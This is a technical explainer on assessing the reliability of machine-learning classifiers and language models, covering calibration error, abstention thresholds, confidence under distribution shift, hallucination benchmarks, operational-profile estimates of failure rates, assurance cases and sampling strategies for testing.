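Errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. If the 40 doubtful answers in the example had been 75% correct instead of 55%, the ECE with two bins would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.12. With a single bin for all 100 answers, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.81, so the ECE would be zero.

Narrow bins contain few answers, so their accuracy varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gave each of the ten answers in a bin a confidence of 0.8, the gap between accuracy and confidence would still average about 10 percentage points. Testers should report how many bins they used and how many answers each contained.

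A low ECE may be based almost entirely on a single bin. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now several generations old, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and asked it to state its confidence in each answer. The ECE was only 0.018 for the 191 answers with a confidence of at least 0.71. But 189 of these were in the bin from 0.9 to 1, so the ECE is little more than a comparison of that bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

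Like an overall error rate, the ECE can hide differences between groups of users, however the bins are chosen. Suppose 90% of the mole-checking program's patients have light skin and 10% have dark skin. The program's confidence is always 0.9, and it is right for 92% of the light-skinned patients and 72% of the dark-skinned ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero even though the program is badly overconfident for patients with dark skin.

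### Abstention

A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Testers try many thresholds and plot risk against coverage.

On a good curve, risk falls steeply as coverage decreases. In the example with 100 answers, 27 are wrong, so a perfect confidence score would keep risk at zero for any coverage up to 73%. A score that ranked answers at random would give a flat line at 27%, and abstaining would create work without reducing risk. Some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, but like the Brier score, it depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the ranking.

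The table shows five points on Ortiz's curve. The error counts and costs are calculated from the published percentages. One unit of cost is the cost of passing one question to a person.

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Errors | Passed to a person | Total cost if an error costs 5 | Total cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 70 | 4 | 354 | 1,404 |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 66 | 8 | 338 | 1,328 |
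| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 18 | 109 | 199 | 469 |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 17 | 111 | 196 | 451 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 1 | 248 | 253 | 268 |

Risk falls steadily as the threshold rises, but coverage drops in large steps. Raising the threshold from 0.625 to 0.71 cuts coverage from 87.7% to 63.7%, because the model's confidence scores were mostly round numbers such as 0.7 and 0.9, and a threshold can't separate answers with the same score. The risk of 1.9% comes from one error in 52 answers, so the true risk could easily be several times higher.

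### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what errors and referrals cost. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_error, while referring the case costs C_referral. The system should answer when

*p* > 1 − C_referral / C_error

Ortiz credits this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 0.9.

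The rule works only if confidence is well calibrated. In the example with 100 answers, a threshold of 0.9 would let the system answer the 60 cases with a confidence of 0.95. Nine of those answers are wrong, which is as bad as 90 referrals, so it would have been better to refer all 60 cases.

Operators who doubt the calibration can choose a threshold by counting errors on labelled cases, as in the table. If one error is as bad as five referrals, 0.83 is the best of the five thresholds for the video questions, and if it is as bad as 20, the best is 0.92. This method needs only good discrimination, but the labelled cases have to resemble those the system will handle in use. The operator should also check the chosen threshold on a second set of cases, because it may have done best on the first set partly by luck. When weighing referrals against errors, the operator should include the mistakes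 of the person who takes over.

### Confidence after a distribution shift

Ortiz summarises two older studies that shaped how researchers think about calibration. In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that modern networks were often overconfident and that temperature scaling corrected this well on data like the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that corrections made after training fell short under distribution shift, while ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated.

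In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) still describes standard networks as typically overconfident, and shows that a small network trained to imitate a large one doesn't necessarily inherit its calibration. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on small photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption. When the corruption was noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Softmax confidence still ranked answers fairly well even where its values were far too high, with its AUROC falling only from 0.920 on undamaged photographs to 0.835 over all 19 corruptions.

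Label shift can also make a system's confidence wrong. Kalita and Singh used retinal scans in which drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. The models had learned that drusen were rare and recognised only 14% of them. When the new frequencies are known, adding the logarithm of the new frequency divided by the old one to each category's score corrects for the shift. For drusen, this adds log(0.25/0.08), or 1.14. With this correction, the models recognised 53% of drusen.

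Unreliable confidence also makes a system worse at referring hard cases. In the cascade that Mitra and colleagues studied, a small network passes doubtful pictures to a large one. They scored its choice of which pictures to pass on, with 0 for random and 1 for ideal, and noise lowered the score from 0.686 to about 0.35. With the mildest noise, the large network was still right 84% of the time and the small one 67%, but poor referral lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 points. On a harder task with 100 categories, the heaviest noise reduced both networks to less than 10% accuracy. Better confidence would not have helped there, since abstaining helps only if someone or something else can handle the case.

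### Whether small changes reveal doubtful answers

If softmax confidence is unreliable, an alternative is to change the input slightly and check whether the answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh tested this idea, called perturbation consistency, by making six mild changes to each picture, such as rotating it by 2 degrees or brightening it by 10%. The consistency score rises when more of the changes leave the answer the same, and falls when they alter the model's confidence.

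On undamaged pictures, the score was worse than plain softmax confidence at separating correct from wrong answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and was lower in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

The reason lies in the margin γ, the gap between the two highest scores. If the top scores are 5.0 and 4.6, the margin is 0.4, and a change to the picture can flip the answer only by moving the scores enough to close that gap. Kalita and Singh proved that whenever an answer flips,

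γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the change in the scores. Answers that flip therefore tend to be those with small margins, which anyone can read from the original output without altering the picture. Consistency could add information only if, at the same margin, the scores moved more for wrong answers than for correct ones. They hardly did: among pictures with similar margins, the size of the movement had an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance.

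Consistency was more useful when the input distorted the confidence. On noisy photographs, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring alone worked best (0.878 against 0.753), probably because blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring is likely to have depended on the noise. But on blurred photographs consistency did worse than the margin, so an operator has to know which kind of damage to expect. Combining consistency with confidence didn't solve this, because the combination gained almost nothing on noise unless Kalita and Singh had fitted it to labelled noisy photographs.

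Altered pictures were more useful when the network's outputs on them were averaged. On undamaged photographs, averaging over slightly shifted and mirrored copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary softmax confidence. For most systems, softmax confidence or the margin is the sensible starting point, and averaging is worth trying where the extra computing time is acceptable.

### When evidence is missing

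An input can also contain too little information to answer the question. Ortiz tested this by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash only 6 frames from each video instead of the usual 15 to 18. At the threshold of 0.71, risk barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Average stated confidence dropped only from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know", because confidence fell much less than the number of frames did.

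This conclusion goes further than the result supports. Confidence should match the chance of being right, not the number of frames, and many questions need only a few frames. Without a threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6% to 27.4%, so accuracy fell by about four points, while confidence fell by about three. With the threshold, the system passed more questions to a person and the error rate held steady, as an operator would want. In Ortiz's main example of overconfidence, the model gave a wrong answer about two dogs with a confidence of 0.70, which the threshold of 0.71 would have rejected.

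Other results in the same study are better evidence of a problem. Ortiz also showed the model only the first or second half of each video and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video, up to 18 frames | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 |
| Whole video, 6 frames | 81.3% | 87.6% | 6.3 |
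| First half, 6 frames | 77.3% | 86.1% | 8.8 |
| Second half, 6 frames | 78.7% | 87.2% | 8.5 |

When half the video was missing, accuracy fell by four or five points but confidence barely changed. The increase in overconfidence is modest, and a test of one old model on 300 questions can't show how current models behave. Still, the result suggests that an operator whose cameras sometimes drop part of a recording should check for missing footage directly instead of relying on the model's confidence.

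### How often language models guess

Most people who use a language model never see a confidence score. They see only whether it answers or admits that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this behaviour for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, difficult enough that only an expert would know the answers. Models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. A grading model then sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The "hallucination rate" is

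*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The results for autumn 2026 use a revised set of questions, so they aren't comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4% each.

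Of the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59%, and it declined or gave a partly correct answer to the rest. The rate leaves out every question it answered correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all Astra's answers are wrong. Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, so the questions it failed were probably a fairly small part of the test.

The table converts the rate into two other measures for models with published accuracy. The last column leaves out partly correct answers, and the figures for Fable are based on the assumption that its net score, explained below, still follows the 2025 formula.

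| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 questions | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4, 2025 questions | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 questions | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 2026 questions | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |

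GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, but slightly more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong. Haiku declined to answer more often and also answered fewer questions correctly. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than Google's, had the third-lowest rate in 2026, at 8%. The rate is most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. These figures don't estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, where questions are often easier and the model may be able to search for the answer.

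Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which Jackson and colleagues defined as

100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

In the 2025 test, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores 0. A model that declined every question would have placed fourth among the 36 models. Under this scoring, a model gets the highest expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold may suit a quiz, but it is much too low for a hospital where a wrong dose does far more harm than a delay.

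## Estimating the chance of error from the way a system is used

An operator could find out how often a classifier will be wrong in use by drawing inputs at random from the operational profile, labelling them and counting the errors. If errors are rare, this takes a great many labels. In their 2021 work on robustness and operational profiles, Zhao and colleagues proposed getting more out of each label. Their method also tests slightly altered versions of the labelled inputs, and weights the results by how often such inputs occur in use. It estimates the probability of misclassification per input,

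λ = ∫ I(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

where, as before, I(*x*) marks the inputs that the classifier gets wrong and Op(*x*) is the density of the operational profile.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They interpret λ as the share of wrong answers in an endless series of independently chosen inputs. Video frames are not independent, since thirty pictures of one stop sign taken within a second are nearly identical. Dong and colleagues therefore count each object once, in the frame where it first becomes large enough to recognise.

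### Turning the integral into a sum

Nobody can check every possible image, so Zhao and colleagues divide the space of inputs into *m* small regions, or cells. Let Op_i be the share of use that falls in cell *i*, and λ_i the chance that the classifier gets a random input from that cell wrong. Inside the cell, Op(*x*) equals Op_i multiplied by the density of *x* among the cell's own inputs. The part of the integral that covers cell *i* is therefore Op_i × λ_i, and adding up the parts gives

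λ = Op_1 λ_1 + Op_2 λ_2 + … + Op_m λ_m

This step involves no approximation. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a road-sign classifier had only three cells.

| Cell | Error rate | Share of use, mild winter | Contribution to λ | Share of use, harsh winter | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.0007 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| Dirty signs | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0050 | 0.25 | 0.0050 |
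| Snow-covered signs | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0200 | 0.15 | 0.0600 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.0257 | 1.00 | 0.0656 |

The classifier misreads 2.57% of signs in the mild winter and 6.56% in the harsh one. The unweighted average of the three error rates is 14.0% in both winters, which is far too high for either.

### Estimating shares and error rates

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

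All inputs in a cell should have the same correct label, because the method compares all the classifier's answers in the cell with that label. The smallest distance between two points of different classes was 0.004013. Cells with sides of 0.004 are too small to hold two such points. The square contains 62,500 of these cells (250 × 250).

To find each cell's share of use, Zhao and colleagues apply kernel density estimation. This places a smooth bump over every recorded input and adds up the bumps, so the estimated density is high where recorded inputs are crowded. For *n* inputs X_1 to X_n measured on a single scale, the estimate is

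Ôp(*x*) = [K((*x* − X_1)/*h*) + … + K((*x* − X_n)/*h*)] / (*n h*)

where K is the shape of the bump, here a bell curve, and the bandwidth *h* sets its width. A cell's share is roughly the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016. The calculation needs no labels, so an operator can use ordinary records of past inputs. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the data shows how uncertain each share is.

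To estimate a cell's error rate, the program picks random points inside the cell, runs the classifier on them and counts the wrong answers. If 3 of 100 are wrong, the estimate is 0.03, with a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 / 99, or about 0.0003.

Writing E for an estimate's mean and V for its variance, Zhao and colleagues combine the results as

E[λ] = Σ_i E[λ_i] E[Op_i]

V[λ] = Σ_i ( E[λ_i]² V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]² V[λ_i] + V[λ_i] V[Op_i] )

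and the upper bound is

U = E[λ] + *z* √V[λ]

where *z* is 1.96 for a confidence of 97.5%.

Suppose each share of use in the mild winter has a standard error (the square root of its variance) of 0.01, and the three error rates have standard errors of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05. Then V[λ] is about 0.000024 and the upper bound is 0.0353. Snow-covered signs make up 5% of use but account for about 93% of the variance, mostly because their share of use is uncertain. The operator would therefore narrow the bound more by recording how often snow covers signs than by testing more snowy pictures.

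### The published estimates

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to two artificial sets of points, one sparse and one dense, and to two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

| Data | Test error | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
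| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

The last two columns differ because of the operational profile. In the Siemens data, errors cluster along the border between the classes, which runs through the crowded middle of the square, so weighting by use raises the estimate. For MNIST, weighting lowers the estimate by two thirds, which means the classifier does better in the more common cells.

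The estimate is below the test error for all three sets of points and above it for both sets of pictures. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to robustness. Classifiers of points rarely change their answer within a cell, so the extra test inputs mostly add correct answers. Image classifiers often change their answer after a slight change to the picture, so the extra inputs add errors.

This explanation leaves a problem, however. If, as Zhao and colleagues assume, their data represent the operational profile, then the ordinary test error is also an estimate of λ. If both estimates are sound, they should roughly agree, but 0.0180 for the test error and 0.0049 for the other estimate are too far apart unless the test set was very small.

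For the pictures, the artificial alterations are a likely cause. In the later version by Dong and colleagues, each CIFAR-10 cell includes changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of about that size made the ordinary network in *PRBench* misclassify many photographs. An estimated λ of 0.23 may therefore reflect heavy noise more than the photographs a real camera would take. For the points, the likely cause is the way the method labels cells that contain no data.

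### The published bounds

The upper bounds for the three sets of points don't follow from the formula. They equal the mean plus 1.96 times the figure in the column labelled variance, but the formula uses the square root of that figure.

| Data | Mean | "Variance" | Published bound | Bound by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse points | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
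| Dense points | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

The column contains either standard errors, in which case the label is wrong and the bounds are right, or variances, in which case the bounds are much too low. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Dong and colleagues reprint all three rows unchanged and without explanation, next to the same formula with its square root.

Even the larger bounds for the Siemens and sparse points are well below the test errors of 0.0180 and 0.0800. The bounds account only for uncertainty in estimating shares and error rates, and under either reading, they would be too low if one of the method's assumptions failed.

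### The six assumptions

The method assumes the recorded data represent the operational profile. Balanced training data do not represent it, so Zhao and colleagues suggest building a separate, unlabelled set of operational data from the records of earlier products, simulation and expert judgement. After release, a program can update the profile as inputs arrive and detect sudden changes. In their paper on operational adversarial examples, Zhao and colleagues expect simulation and artificially varied data to be essential for learning a profile quickly, but simulation covers only the conditions somebody thought to include.

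An operator who can't determine the shares exactly can still report a range. If snow covers between 5% and 15% of signs, and the share of clean signs changes by the opposite amount, λ for the three-cell classifier lies between 0.0257 and 0.0656. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends such ranges when precise frequencies can't be justified, and proposes judging a profile by whether it helps predict what happens in later use. Testing the system on more inputs does not correct a wrong profile.

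The method also assumes that an error in one cell's estimated share or error rate is independent of errors in the others. This can't be strictly true, since the shares must add up to 1. In the Siemens example the bandwidth was 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so neighbouring cells' shares are estimated from almost the same data and will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose 100 cells each contribute 0.0001 to λ, with a standard error of 0.00002. Their total has a standard error of 0.0002 if the errors are independent and 0.002 if they are perfectly correlated. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify but defend it as a first approximation.

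Zhao and colleagues also assume that inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and that all inputs in a cell smaller than this distance share one label. Developers can estimate the distance from the closest such pair in their data. This estimate can be too large but not too small, because new data may include a closer pair. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise measuring the distance again as data accumulate and redrawing the cells if it changes much. If a cell turns out to contain two labels, they cautiously set its error rate to 1.

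Cells without data are a more serious problem, because nobody knows their correct label. The program runs the classifier on random inputs from such a cell and takes the most common answer as correct. Suppose the inputs in one of these cells are stop signs half covered in snow, and the classifier reads 90% of them as speed limit signs. The program then takes "speed limit" as the correct label and estimates an error rate of 10%, when the true rate is 90%. The method therefore cannot detect consistent mistakes in cells without data. This would help explain why the estimate for the sparse points was about a tenth of the test error, while the estimate for the dense points was two thirds of it.

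Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. That is enough with two classes, but not with ten. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so a classifier that labels 30% of a cell's inputs correctly and gives the other 70% the same wrong label satisfies the assumption, yet the vote picks the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that handling regions where the classifier performs very poorly would require a new detection method or human labelling.

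The last assumption, that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, is seldom realistic. Dusk, for example, darkens a whole picture, whereas picking inputs from a cell with equal probability changes each pixel separately. Developers can use a more realistic distribution if they have evidence for one.

### Too many cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A square needs 62,500 cells, but an MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range into just two parts would produce about 10^236 cells.

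Zhao and colleagues worked around this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and the other reconstructs the picture from the list. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided the space of these lists into cells, estimated how common each cell was, and kept only the most common, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. To find a cell's error rate, they tested altered pictures in the original pixel space, using a sampling method designed for rare events. At the published speeds of 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10 if the cells run one after another.

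The workaround has drawbacks. The sampling method gives no variance for its estimates, so there are no upper bounds for the pictures. The compressed lists capture only the kinds of variation in the autoencoder's training data, which may not include snow. The discarded cells also need an error rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming the worst case for the rest. This could raise λ by as much as 0.01, which would be too much for a system that is allowed to misread only one sign in 1,000.

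### How Dong and colleagues changed the estimate

Dong and colleagues abandoned the attempt to cover the whole input space. They draw *k* regions at random, each centred on the reconstruction of a recorded picture, and compute

E[λ] = (*w*_1 λ_1 + … + *w*_k λ_k) / (*w*_1 + … + *w*_k)

where the weight *w*_i is the estimated density of the operational profile at region *i*. Each region takes its label from a recorded picture, so no vote is necessary, but inputs unlike any recorded picture drop out of the calculation. The new upper bound requires a seventh assumption, that nearly all the uncertainty comes from which regions were drawn and hardly any from the estimates of their weights and error rates.

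| Network | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The earlier estimate for MNIST was 0.0365. Revising the method made the estimate 77 times lower for a network with the same test error. The new estimate is about a fiftieth of that error.

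The weights may be part of the reason. If the recorded pictures represent actual use, common kinds of picture already account for more of the regions, so weighting by density counts their frequency twice. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures are of a common kind with an error rate of 1%, and 10 are of a rare kind with an error rate of 20%. The true λ is 2.9%. If the density around the common pictures is nine times as high, the weighted formula gives 1.2%. The weights would be correct if the regions were spread evenly over the input space.

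Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two robots. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage. The other was a real ground vehicle that detected five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the estimated λ for the underwater vehicle. For the ground vehicle, it reduced the average precision of sign detection from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it lowers accuracy too much.

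Dong and colleagues came closest to an independent check with a medical tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Their estimate of the tool's chance of error matched the result of 100,000 random tests. But the tool is a decision tree with 11 inputs, so the match is weak evidence that such estimates are accurate for networks that read images.

### From an error rate to a safety argument

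A value of λ doesn't show whether a vehicle is safe. Dong and colleagues therefore place it in an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports detailed claims, and these support a general one. British regulators require such cases for nuclear plants. Dong and colleagues start with the general claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replace it with the more precise claim that the vehicle meets a list of safety requirements. They then derive a requirement for the classifier in three stages.

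1. **Find the hazards.** Experts go through each flow of data in the system and ask what would happen if it arrived too late, had the wrong value or did not arrive at all. For the underwater vehicle, a misclassified object could lead to erratic steering, a collision or a failed inspection.
2. **Trace the consequences.** Engineers write down the chain of events from the misclassification to the harm, such as coming too close to an oil pipe.
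3. **Calculate the probabilities.** They join the chains into a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures cause the harm.

Suppose the vehicle comes too close to a pipe only if its classifier misreads the pipe and its sonar misses it. If the sonar misses 2% of pipes and the tolerable risk is one in 10,000 per pipe, the classifier's error rate must be below 0.0001 / 0.02, or 0.5%. This assumes the two fail independently, which may not be true if murky water affects both.

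The tolerable level of risk has to be set separately from the calculation. Dong and colleagues discuss several principles from existing regulation, such as a French rule that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they favour comparing it with human divers and remote operators, but warn that performance records for these may be lacking. They set no numerical target, so the case study doesn't show that the vehicle is safe enough.

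The rest of the argument supports the claim that λ is below the required value. It has one branch for each step of the method: dividing the inputs, estimating the profile, estimating the error rates and combining them. Every assumption appears as a separate claim that must be justified for the application. This separation is probably the most useful part of the work, because a reviewer can see where the argument depends on, for instance, representative data. Dong and colleagues develop the argument only for classification, but a camera system must also locate objects, detect them in time and track them.

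### Language models

Language models have no obvious equivalent of cells. Two pictures that differ by one step in each pixel value almost certainly show the same thing, but adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, therefore use kinds of task in place of cells. Their method, HIP-LLM, groups tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and divides these into subdomains. If θ_ij is the chance of success on a task from subdomain *j* of domain *i*, the overall chance of success is

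*p* = Σ_i W_i Σ_j Ω_ij θ_ij

where W_i is the domain's share of use and Ω_ij is the subdomain's share within the domain. The chance of *n* tasks without a failure is again *p*^n, provided that each task starts in a new session without memory of the others.

HIP-LLM estimates the success rates with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a prior belief. It shares information between subdomains of the same domain, so results on one kind of coding task also inform the estimate for another. Assessors rarely agree on one prior, so the method uses a range of priors and reports a range of estimates. For example, suppose a model succeeds on 8 of 10 tasks and the prior counts as one to three extra successes and one to three extra failures. The estimated success rate is between 0.64 and 0.79. With 800 successes in 1,000 tasks, the same priors give almost exactly 0.80.

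Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, all much weaker than today's best. On two sets of reading questions, GPT-4o got 90.9% and 55.2% right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0% and 84.0%. The table shows what these accuracies imply for three mixtures of questions.

| Share of questions from the harder set | GPT-4o, one question | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one question | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
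|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 26% | 89% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 4% | 87% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 85% | 19% |

The two models differ little for someone who mostly asks the easier questions but a lot for someone who mostly asks the harder ones. The mixtures are hypothetical because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use and based their main profile on the sizes of the test sets. Some of their results also conflict. With that profile, GPT-4o comes last of the four models when calculated from the published accuracies, at about 68%, but the paper ranks it second and gives all four models between 80% and 87%.

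HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent, so it doesn't suit long conversations, where one misunderstanding can spoil several later answers. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model instead. In such a model, the interaction is always in one of several states that can't be observed directly. Each state has its own failure rate, and the state can change from one task to the next. Failures then come in clusters, as they would if a chatbot lost track of what its user wanted.

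Zhao's 2026 paper adds back the variation within a cell. The profile gives the frequency of each kind of request, and a second distribution gives how often a particular group of users would word it in each way. Suppose 80% of customers phrase a billing question plainly and get a wrong answer 1% of the time, while 20% mix two languages and get a wrong answer 10% of the time. The failure rate for that question is 2.8%, but a test with one plain wording would put it at 1%. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt moved one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Test requests that come from real users in their natural proportions already include this variation, so adding paraphrases would count it twice.

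Zhao illustrates a complete claim with invented numbers for a customer-support service. The service is acceptable only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support using the service, although the true rate may well be low enough. Zhao states that nobody has yet validated the whole procedure against failures in real use. The procedure would need further work to cover agents, because one action can change the conditions for the next.

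## Choosing which inputs to label when testing

In Zhao's customer-support example, the estimated failure rate was low enough but its upper bound was too high. Labelling more conversations would bring the bound closer to the estimate. The service has plenty of recorded conversations, but labelling them takes people's time, and other labels are much harder to get. A hospital may need a biopsy to find out whether a scan shows a malignant tumour, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*.

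A tester with a limited number of labels wants an unbiased estimate of the failure rate (neither too high nor too low on average), a narrow margin of error, and many mistakes for developers to study. The cell-based method gets more information from each label by also testing altered copies of the input. Testers can also choose carefully which inputs to label.

### Simple random sampling

The simplest method is to label *n* recorded inputs drawn at random and estimate the failure rate as the share the system got wrong. If the true failure rate is θ, the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*), so halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

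To claim with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If the rate were 0.001 or higher, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row would be at most 0.999^*n*, which drops to 5% at *n* = 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is 3 divided by the rate. A plan that tolerates one failure takes about 4,740 tests, and the tester has to choose the plan before seeing the results.

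Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing, which requires 2,995 tests without a failure.

A network can also look perfect on a small sample by luck. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) tested a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.05% accuracy. Of 30 small random samples, 18 contained no mistakes, which would suggest 100% accuracy. A random sample of 50 labeled inputs has a 0.9905^50, or 62%, chance of containing no mistakes.

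### Labelling doubtful inputs more often

Most labels in a random sample go to inputs that the model handles correctly. A tester who has some idea where the mistakes are can label more inputs there and then correct for having done so. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator makes this correction by dividing each result by the input's chance of selection:

θ̂ = (1/(*nN*)) · Σ z_i / π_i

Here *N* is the number of recorded inputs, z_i is 1 if the model got the *i*th selected input wrong and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the chance of selecting that input on any one draw. If every input has the same chance, 1/*N*, the formula gives the ordinary share of wrong answers.

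Suppose a classifier has processed 1,000 photographs. It was confident about 900, of which it got 1% wrong, and unsure about 100, of which it got 30% wrong. It therefore made 9 + 30 = 39 mistakes, a failure rate of 0.039. The tester doesn't know these error rates and can label only 100 of the photographs.

A random sample of 100 photographs reveals about 4 mistakes. Labelling 50 photographs from each group reveals about 15, but the uncorrected error rate would be about 15%, which is far too high. Reweighting counts each mistake in the confident group as 1.8 mistakes and each in the unsure group as 0.2. On average, the estimate is then (0.5 × 1.8 + 15 × 0.2)/100, or 0.039 again.

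| Labels for confident and unsure inputs | Mistakes exposed | Standard error | Standard error if both groups had 3.9% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 90 and 10 | 3.9 | 0.0194 | 0.0194 |
| 50 and 50 | 15.5 | 0.0142 | 0.0248 |
| 66 and 34 | 10.9 | 0.0135 | 0.0217 |

Random sampling would need about 185 labels to match the precision of the 50–50 split. The last row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. This split is the most precise, but it exposes fewer mistakes than the 50–50 split, so a tester has to decide which matters more. The last column shows that if confidence were unrelated to mistakes, both uneven splits would be less precise than random sampling, though still unbiased.

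*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a way to choose which posts to label on a content platform. A model gives each post a risk score, which affects only the post's chance of selection and is not used as a label. A language model then labels the selected posts, and people check its accuracy over time.

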